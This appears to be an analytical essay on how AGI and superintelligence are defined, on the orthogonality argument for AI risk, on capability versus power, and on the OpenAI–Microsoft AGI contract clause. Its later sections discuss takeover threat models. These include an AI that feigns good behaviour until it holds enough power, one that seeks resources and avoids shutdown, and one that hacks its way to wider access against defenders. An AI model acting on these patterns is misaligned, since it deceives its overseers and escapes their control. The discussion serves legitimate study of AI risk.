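Most definitions don't say what tools the humans may use. Since tools improve, an unchanged machine could count as superhuman one year and not the next. Genewein and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, people could build a superintelligence and let it do the task for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem for the economic definition. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper and people move to other work, so the set of valuable tasks changes. Imagine an economy with ten kinds of work, each worth £10 billion a year. An AI that outperforms people at six of them does 60 per cent of the work by value, which meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. If competition then cuts the value of those six to £1 billion each, the total falls to £46 billion and the AI's share to 13 per cent. The AI's abilities haven't changed, but it no longer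 outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Fixing a date solves both problems. We could ask whether AI outperforms people with 2020 tools at most of the work that was valuable in 2020, weighted by 2020 prices. The answer would depend only on the AI, although it would gradually become less interesting. Machines have long outperformed people at most of the work that people did in 1800, but nobody thinks this makes them generally intelligent.

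### The most explicit bar

Genewein and colleagues' definition specifies a date and the other missing details, and each part addresses a particular problem.

- **A large group of experts.** A single AI system may consist of millions of copies working at once, so it is hard to say where an individual AI ends and a collective begins. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by setting the system against the best that any well-coordinated group could achieve, recruited from the whole human population. If one genius would do better than the group, the system has to beat the genius.
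- **Ten years on one problem.** This is roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. With 20,000 experts, it comes to 200,000 years of expert work.
- **2010 technology.** The date keeps the human side fixed. Genewein and colleagues say that the experts also couldn't build a superintelligence first with the time and tools allowed.
- **Ten times the speed.** The AI would have about a year to do better than the experts did in ten.
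- **Virtually all tasks.** This excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaGo at the game of Go and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins.

This bar is probably higher than Bostrom's. A machine far better than every individual at nearly everything would fit his definition but might still lose to 20,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues accept that other bars are possible, and say that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

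But the date creates a new problem because it limits the experts' tools and not the AI's. A modern data centre running ordinary simulation software could beat people with 2010 computers at some calculations, but only because computers have improved. Tasks that involve later inventions are also unfair to the experts. To measure ability instead of equipment, we would have to leave out such tasks or give both sides the same computers.

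Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about equally well with and without a large group of people helping it. This is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, since it allows people to use the AI. It doesn't need to specify a date, and we could test it directly in some domains, as centaur chess did. Genewein and colleagues rejected it partly because it might set the bar much higher, if people with AI can keep improving on what the AI does alone. They also thought it was misleading, because even if people could add nothing to the thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

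### What would show that a system had passed?

Nobody can run the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe. At $100,000 a year for each expert, the human side would cost $20 billion for a single problem, and the experts couldn't forget what they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call their definitions informal and say they don't need a precise threshold, because intelligence on the Legg–Hutter measure is a continuum. The standard is therefore useful for discussion but provides no way to check whether a system meets it.

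Historical records could partly replace the contest. If a research field of known size worked on a problem for ten years without solving it, and a machine then solves it in a few weeks, the machine has beaten that field on that problem. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because other people can check a proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed, computer-checkable AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. But few mathematical problems have ever had thousands of people working on them together. We would also need to choose the problems in advance, since a list of AI successes leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve.

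We could also run smaller contests and extrapolate. Suppose an AI beats teams of ten experts. Whether it would also beat 20,000 experts depends on how much a group's results improve with its size. The larger group would be 2,000 times as strong as the team if results improve in proportion to size, but only about 45 times as strong if they improve with the square root of size. The right figure surely differs between tasks such as proving theorems and cataloguing insects.

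It is much easier to show that a system has *not* passed, because it only takes a few experts who beat it at a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues notice the same asymmetry in five tests that the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed for AGI, which include understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Failing some of these may show that a system isn't AGI, but passing all five might not show that it is. Researchers still have no agreed test even for AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, says that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for governments to respond to it.

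### Is beating people at work a fact about the AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the economic definition makes a "category error". They argue that whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work is a fact about the state of the world, because it depends on how people redesign their organisations and what they allow AI to do. For example, they say that we shouldn't let AI systems conduct large experiments on people without human control, so AI can't do a medical researcher's job however capable it becomes. They conclude that it would be absurd to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

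This is a good objection to the charter's wording if "outperform" describes what is happening in the economy. Morris and colleagues had already criticised the charter for seeming to require deployment, and they recommend defining AGI by potential, so that a system qualifies if it *could* replace workers, even if laws or customs prevent it. A surgeon who loses her licence can still operate as well as before. Similarly, we can ask whether an AI would run a clinical trial better than a human researcher if a hospital gave both the same permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction between capability and power supports this reply, since they describe capability as an intrinsic property of an AI system.

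Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also has a practical side, which the reply doesn't answer. They argue that we won't know whether AI could do most jobs until we use it everywhere, because no laboratory can reproduce the messiness of real work. Morris and colleagues want tests to use realistic tasks that people value, and the more realistic the tasks become, the closer the test comes to deployment. But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate how widely we would have to use AI to find out. A drug trial can show whether a drug works without treating the whole population. Similarly, researchers could randomly assign real tasks to AI or to people in a few hundred firms and learn a lot about the rest of the economy.

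Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether a definition concerns what a system can do or what happens in the world. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The median researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires deployment. The need for deployment probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap, since they also report that rewording a question about the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

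### Does jaggedness make the definition incoherent?

A common objection to AGI is that AI abilities are too uneven for the idea of "reaching" it to make sense. A system might write software like an expert and fail at simple physical reasoning, and there is no agreed way to combine the two results. Sarma and colleagues reply that if AGI means doing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition is still coherent. A jagged system simply hasn't reached the human level everywhere yet. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report under the researchers' direction, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.)

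The reply is correct, for the same reason that one mind can dominate another even if intelligence has many dimensions. But it works only for definitions that require all tasks, or nearly all. RAND's own definition of AGI refers to *most* economically valuable work, so it still needs a way to count and weigh the tasks.

Sarma and colleagues also concede that the definition is of little help in measuring progress. They write that a system that exceeds people in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it. If it fails in the other 20 per cent because it can't form long-term memories, a single invention might fix nearly all of those failures. But if each domain needs its own solution, the last 20 per cent could take longer than the first 80.

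Goldfeder and colleagues reject task-based definitions more broadly. A table in their paper gives a reason for rejecting each of seven well-known definitions, and the charter's wording appears in it twice. One row credits the wording to Morris and colleagues. There, Goldfeder and colleagues call it inconsistent because it covers only part of what people do and so isn't general. In the other row, they call it impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing. The two criticisms are compatible, since they say that some definitions fail for several reasons.

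The consistency complaint is about the word "general". If OpenAI called its goal "economically dominant AI" instead, the complaint would disappear and nothing else would change. The complaint doesn't affect "superintelligence".

The complaint about assessment is more serious, although we don't need to test a system on every task. If we draw tasks at random from a list and the system beats humans on all of the first 59, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would beat them on at least 95 per cent of the list. But someone has to write that list. Government classifications of occupations provide a rough list of paid work, but nobody has a list of all the domains that people find interesting. Goldfeder and colleagues' own concept, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, has the same problem, because it requires a system to be able to exceed humans at anything important that people can do.

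### What the clarity costs

Task-based definitions answer the objection that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. A reader with a full description of a machine could say at least roughly whether it would beat 20,000 experts with 2010 tools, and none of the four choices requires a theory of intelligence. But a machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and not by that of Genewein and colleagues, so people who disagree about whether a superintelligence exists may be using different definitions.

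These definitions can't show that a superintelligence is possible. If people are already close to the limit in many domains, a clear definition makes it easier to see that nothing could meet it. The definitions also give no reason to think anything special happens when a system meets them, and details such as the year 2010, or ten years instead of eight, aren't significant.

The definitions also become harder to test as they get closer to what people usually mean by superintelligence. An examiner could find out within a month whether an AI completes tax returns better than 90 per cent of accountants. Checking that it beats the best individual at most kinds of mental work would take a large research programme. We could only infer that it beats whole research fields at virtually everything, based on many smaller results and assumptions about how much more people can achieve in large groups.

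## Do arguments about superintelligence change the meaning of "intelligence" midway?

An argument can fail even if all its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that Maria is a good chess player, that good people keep their promises, and that Maria will therefore keep hers. "Good" means skilled in the first claim and morally admirable in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Because of this mistake, called equivocation, the argument gives us no reason to think Maria is honest, though she may be. We could repair it by adding that skilled chess players are usually honest, but we would need evidence for that.

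Several critics think the main argument for fearing superintelligence makes a similar mistake. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will greatly exceed human intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence gives a greater ability to reach goals.
3. Any goal can go with any level of intelligence.
4. So a superintelligent AI could take control of the world in pursuit of harmful goals.

Bostrom calls premise 3 the orthogonality thesis because he treats intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, and thinks more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal. The usual illustration is an imaginary AI whose only goal is making paperclips, and which turns the whole world, including us, into paperclips.

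### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that premises 1 and 3 are about different kinds of intelligence. They merge the first two premises into the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They say this claim requires more of the general intelligence that humans have, while premise 3 concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" in roughly this sense when he presented the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read this way, but that together they don't support the conclusion.

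They then look for a single meaning that would work in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, premise 3 becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that other things matter, and a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to as well.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but doesn't endanger anyone, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it dominated the world. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could think this broadly wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile. They compare a foot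 soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps rethinking the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They conclude that an AI with the general's breadth could also rethink its goals.

One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so premise 3 also applies to it. Müller and Cannon answer that premise 3 would then apply only to the instrumental part.

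In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) responds by treating all intelligence as instrumental, because he can't think of any aspect of it that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would need a standard for "better", and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would decide against it.

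Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts a new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player supposedly couldn't have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it's true. More intelligence makes us less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone without changing the number of wins has no negative utility, so an intelligent Go player would reject the claim.

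This reply works only if "negative utility" has no objective moral meaning that would move every sufficiently intelligent mind. Häggström says his reasoning would mostly fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind that knows them will act on them.

He doubts that they are all true, but thinks we should give the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the combination is false. If the combination has a one-in-four chance of being true, and its truth would guarantee our safety, the risk falls to 7.5 per cent. But its truth might not guarantee our safety. Häggström points out that Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure.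 A perfectly moral machine might then replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than we can.

I think Häggström's reply has a different weakness. It assumes an AI with one stable final goal. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, but a paperclip maker has no other goal to compare with making paperclips. Real AI systems may be more like us. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and nobody knows whether these models have anything like a single final goal. If an AI had several competing goals, reflection could change which one it followed. The change might not be good for us, though, since people have reasoned their way to terrible goals as well as good ones.

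The argument also needs much less than premise 3 claims. It requires only that some harmful goals can go with a very high level of intelligence, not that *any* goal can go with any level. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the LessWrong post that introduced Müller and Cannon's paper, itself says that a superintelligence "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that great ability guarantees harmless goals, which is a much stronger claim than that intelligent minds can reflect. So Müller and Cannon's charge exposes a hidden premise, that reflection wouldn't reliably lead a very capable AI to abandon a harmful goal, but it doesn't refute the argument. They accept that they could be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage anyway.

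*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim that intelligent AI with bad goals is theoretically possible, and then relying on a stronger claim when they argue that work on AI should be a priority. The criticism is fair. If we know only that harmful goals are possible, we can conclude only that a takeover is possible, and we need other evidence to say how likely it is.

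### Is cognitive ability the same as the ability to reach goals?

Some defenders avoid Müller and Cannon's charge by choosing one meaning at the start. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as Legg and Hutter do, in terms of achieving goals, and call it "optimization power". Premise 2 is then true by definition. But premise 1 becomes much harder to support, because it now means that AI will be far better than people at getting results in the world, which high scores on mathematics and coding tests don't show.

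The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks people overlook this gap. His book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2017) starts from the complaint that discussions of superintelligent AI rarely explain what intelligence is. His *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, and says that cognitive abilities are only part of what lets us achieve goals. The charge therefore concerns premise 2, which is trivial if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals but needs evidence if it means cognitive ability.

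Vinding disputes the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. A clever person without arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion, however well they understood the situation. Vinding attributes human success to upright walking, hands, vocal cords and a brain that can acquire culture, which together let people build up tools over generations.

The lion example is less persuasive for AI because the head has nobody to help it, whereas an AI with an internet connection could pay or persuade people to act for it. How much the lack of a body matters therefore depends largely on whether the AI can reach such people.

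Vinding also mentions John von Neumann, a mathematical genius who reportedly wanted to bomb America's enemies as soon as possible. Vinding thinks that putting him in charge would have been a poor way to achieve world domination, and that successful politicians are better examples of people skilled at gaining power. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would be good at gaining power just because it is brilliant at mathematics. But Bostrom's superintelligence would by definition also be much better than politicians at politics, so the example doesn't count against it.

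Vinding's comparison with economic output is more damaging. He suggests that we can better predict a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve their goals from the world's total output than from that person's IQ. An ordinary traveller today can cross the Atlantic in a few hours, which the cleverest person alive in 1700 couldn't do. Jebari and Lundborg add that techne, which includes what people can do with technology, varies more between people than intelligence does. They infer that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually, since they would have a wider range to pass through.

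The excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines* from Vinding's book quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel uses computers to design better chips, then uses computers built with those chips to design the next ones. Yet its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding adds that even such a company contributes only modestly to the world economy, on which it depends entirely.

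The word "human" in premise 1 is also ambiguous, because it could refer to individuals or to humanity as a whole. A company can already do far more than any individual, but no company could defeat everyone else put together. Similarly, an AI that exceeds every individual, or even the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition, might still be weaker than billions of people with their own tools and AI systems. To support the conclusion, premise 1 would have to be about humanity as a whole.

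Defenders often fill this gap by comparing us with chimpanzees, since our cognitive advantage gave us control over them as a species. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that modern humans' lead over chimpanzees in understanding and technology is "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". If he is right, we can learn little from the comparison about a contest between two sides that both have language and technology. But AI could have other advantages that we lack entirely, such as the ability to copy everything it has learned into another machine.

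One argument Vinding answers is that technology makes a quick AI takeover easier, because better tools amplify any advantage in intelligence. He thinks a takeover could become harder, because everyone else has better tools too, an AI would have more technology to master, and society would know more about the risks. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on how many important tools a computer can operate directly.

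Vinding's charge defeats a simple version of the argument that infers control of the world directly from test results, but not a version that adds the missing premise that AI's cognitive lead would be large enough to outweigh all the other advantages people have. That premise might be true, but it isn't part of what "intelligence" means.

### Is capability the same as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they write that discussions of AGI risk confuse a system's capability to solve tasks with its power to change its environment. That power depends on where and how people let the system operate. For example, a program that can plan a bank transfer has no power to make one until somebody connects it to an account.

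Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei first lists things the AI can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. He then lists actions such as using the internet, giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor say the first list describes capability and the second describes power that people would have to grant.

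They are right that the lists differ, but Amodei doesn't equivocate, because he states both conditions openly. We might similarly define a "working surgeon" as someone who can operate and has a hospital that lets them. Someone would equivocate if they showed only that an AI meets the first condition and concluded that it meets the second. Some items also belong partly in both lists. Directing an experiment, for example, takes both permission and skill.

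In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps. Increasing capability may lead to increasing power, and increasing power may lead to a loss of control. They say people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, and so try to prevent the second by making sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

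### The argument without the word "intelligence"

We can avoid all three ambiguities by naming tasks, as Carlsmith does, and stating the missing premises:

1. Some AI system will be much better than the best human teams at planning, persuasion, hacking, scientific research and running organisations.
2. Such a system could have goals that are harmful to us, and reflecting on them wouldn't reliably change them.
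3. Such a system could turn the access that people give it into enough power to take control, even if people resisted with the help of other AI systems.
4. So an AI could take control in pursuit of harmful goals.

No word changes its meaning here, so the fallacy is gone. But the conclusion now depends mostly on premise 3, which the phrase "ability to reach goals" obscured in the original argument. Being better at a list of tasks doesn't guarantee that ability, as the chess games at odds illustrate. Someone who rejects premise 3 can still accept that AI will surpass us at every task on the list.

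Defenders reply that a capable system can gain more access. Häggström, following Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down would help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably pursue both. Some capabilities are also abilities to gain access. A good hacker can break into systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and a good persuader can talk people into giving permission. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power depends on how people design the environment, but a capable AI could influence the designers or find flaws in the design.

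People may also hand over access because it's useful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling it "an ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. They say that if a person must approve every decision, the person usually ends up approving them without real scrutiny, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer other controls, including monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. They also expect companies to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

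That filter should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions. It is less reliable against one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an important engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They note that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals.

Whether access accumulates therefore depends on how fast an AI can gain it and how fast people can take it away. Suppose an AI starts with improper access to 1 per cent of a country's important computers. Each month it increases its access by 30 per cent, and defenders then remove some of the total. If they remove 40 per cent each month, the AI has access to about 0.05 per cent of the computers after a year. If they remove 10 per cent, it has access to about 6.6 per cent and the figure is still rising. The AI is equally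 capable in both cases, but its power shrinks in one and grows in the other.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reply about access doesn't establish premise 3, because an AI that can gain some access might still lose it faster than it gains more. Narayanan and Kapoor's charge shows that the premise needs support but doesn't refute it, since a more capable AI could gain access faster, and defenders with similar AI could remove that access faster. Their claim that people can keep AI a tool "regardless of capability level" also needs evidence, since it assumes that defenders will keep up however capable the AI becomes.

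## Is AGI a milestone?

If an AI's effect on the world depends on the access people give it, no level of ability can by itself mark when the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), arguing that AGI wouldn't bring a sudden change in AI systems or their effects. In their view, businesses, developers and policymakers would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI, under any definition.

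The essay appeared soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, which some commentators were already calling AGI. Sceptics usually answer such claims by saying that nobody agrees on a definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses the point. If AGI is such a momentous achievement, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it?

### The bomb and the reactor

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a good milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had immediate effects, contributing to a quick end to the Second World War and then to a new world order. Many people expect AGI to be similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect no clear threshold and no immediate impact, and they aren't sure that AGI would transform the economy even in the long run.

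However, a milestone can matter without being much like a bomb. On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction produced about half a watt and changed nothing outside the building. But the physicists had known beforehand what would count as success, could tell from their instruments when they had achieved it, and had good reason to think that much larger reactions would follow. The first bomb exploded two and a half years later. Some momentous changes, such as the Industrial Revolution, don't even have a starting date that people could identify at the time.

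So AGI could be far less obvious than a bomb and still be a milestone, if people could specify a threshold in advance and knew that crossing it would make something important possible. Most of the essay's case depends on its claim that no definition of AGI provides such a threshold.

### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. They think each kind produces a criterion that is either too strict or too weak.

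OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a system that met this definition would unquestionably matter. But they consider whether a system meets it to be a fact about the world, which nobody could confirm until AI was in use everywhere, and by then the confirmation would no longer be news.

Researchers who want AI to resemble a human mind ask instead whether a system understands cause and effect, plans, and picks up new skills as we do. These abilities are hard to observe, so researchers rely on tests of behaviour. The most famous is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person exchanging messages with it can't tell that it's a machine. Developers have built systems that pass such tests without the human-like workings the tests were meant to reveal. Even a perfect test of those workings would be too strict for Narayanan and Kapoor's purposes,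 because AI's abilities are uneven and they expect it to have transformative effects long before it is human-like in every respect.

The most common definitions of AGI rely on test scores. For example, a Metaculus forecasting question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such definitions are easy to apply but too weak, because developers can raise test scores without making the system more useful.

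Older, informal tests avoid this problem, but they can be vague or narrow. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It also mentions the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. Office politics has no clear standard for passing. A machine can't memorise every kitchen in advance, but one that makes good coffee may be unable to do much else.

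Narayanan and Kapoor think all these definitions fail for the same reason. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, but a definition has to refer to properties of the system, and the same system can have very different effects depending on how people use it. They conclude that whether a system will transform the world is still undetermined when it is released, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

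There is a similar gap between an earthquake's magnitude and the damage it does, which also depends on where people live and how well they build. Magnitude is still very useful to know, but nobody has found a magnitude at which earthquakes become disasters. The argument seems to establish the same about AI systems. We can learn a lot from measuring them before release, but we shouldn't expect any particular score to be the one that matters.

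Events are sometimes recognised only in retrospect. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007. The date was real, but the announcement came too late to help anyone prepare. AGI would be harder to date than a recession if its effects built up over decades, because many models would have contributed. Historians could credit the first system with the necessary abilities, the first one that hospitals and banks trusted, or the software that connected the two.

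### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects

They expect no shock mainly because electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread, since new products, training, reorganisation and rules take time. They add that even the Industrial Revolution never produced spectacular growth in any one year. Annual growth averaged below 3 per cent and was remarkable because it continued for decades. At 3 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years.

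They apply the same reasoning to the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. In May 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They didn't expect either side to keep a lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of specialists in private companies can't keep secrets. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a few months' lead matters little, and the country that makes better use of AI will gain more than the one that invents it.

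Past experience is good evidence about technologies that depend on people to adapt them, but weaker evidence about a system that could develop the products and retrain the staff itself. Such a system would remove some of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor list, but it couldn't pass laws or make a hospital trust it. They also point out that the slowest sector limits long-term growth, and that cheap steam power alone wouldn't have given ancient Rome an industrial revolution. So the argument is strong for AI like today's, but weaker for the kind of AI whose arrival people want to call a milestone.

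### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made a lot of money depend on the arrival of AGI. OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it. To cover its costs, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described an AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

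The contract used a different test. It became public in 2026 through exhibits in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost exactly the charter's wording. A system could pass one test and fail the other. If it matched the best experts in twenty academic fields, it would pass the first test but could fail the contract's test, because few people work in those fields. A system that did most ordinary jobs slightly better than the people who now do them could pass the contract's test without reaching world-expert level in anything.

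OpenAI later said, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences wouldn't cover such a system. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) says that people saw OpenAI's sole right to decide as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

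The next version of the test became public through leaked documents. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the report, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming humans at work, and notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

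The profit threshold makes sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would lose its rights only after OpenAI could pay it in full, but it's an odd description of AI. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot that carried advertisements, while a laboratory that gave away a brilliant system would earn nothing. The threshold is also less objective than it looks, because the reported wording concerns systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, and somebody would have to judge whether a system had that ability before the money arrived.

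In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The end of OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, among other things, depended on the panel's answer. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

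Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI in its statement of 27 April, and the terms now depend on dates.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
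| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The April statement says the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the new deal eliminates it. The statement doesn't say so directly, but it's hard to see what a declaration of AGI would now change between the two companies.

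The clause doesn't show that anything special happens to AI systems at the point of AGI. Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a fortune, which, taken literally, contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such a declaration isn't an "actionable event". But the consequences came entirely from the contract, just as a 65th birthday can entitle someone to a pension without changing their health overnight.

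The history of the AGI clause mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In seven years the companies went from a phrase in a charter to a reported profit figure, then to a panel without published criteria, and finally to calendar dates. But the vagueness of AGI probably isn't the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause of the last renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. Vague terms such as "reasonable notice" also work in contracts, because courts can decide what they mean. The AGI clause caused more trouble because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and for most of that time OpenAI had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached. So the episode is good evidence that AGI makes a bad contractual trigger when the parties have opposite interests, and weaker evidence that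 the concept is empty.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it in OpenAI's o3. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, called o3 a "jagged AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such claims are crazy. OpenAI had trained o3 to search the web and use tools as part of its reasoning. When asked to compare products, for example, it could read reviews to find out which features mattered, then use those features to search again.

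Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future system with the same design that always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. Building it would take only better engineering and more training, not a scientific breakthrough. But unlike an office worker, it couldn't learn from experience without an update to its training. If it worked out how to use a new software library for one customer, it would have to work it out again for the next. They say this system would arguably be AGI under some definitions but would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. They take this to show that those definitions require too little.

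Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for why people looking at the same model disagreed so sharply. General ability turns into useful work at different speeds in different fields, and each observer is thinking of a different field. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI could do most of a translator's work by 2024, most of a programmer's by 2027 and most of a nurse's by 2045. The translator, the programmer and the nurse could each sincerely give a different year for the arrival of AGI while agreeing about what the machines could do. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although people find the task trivial.

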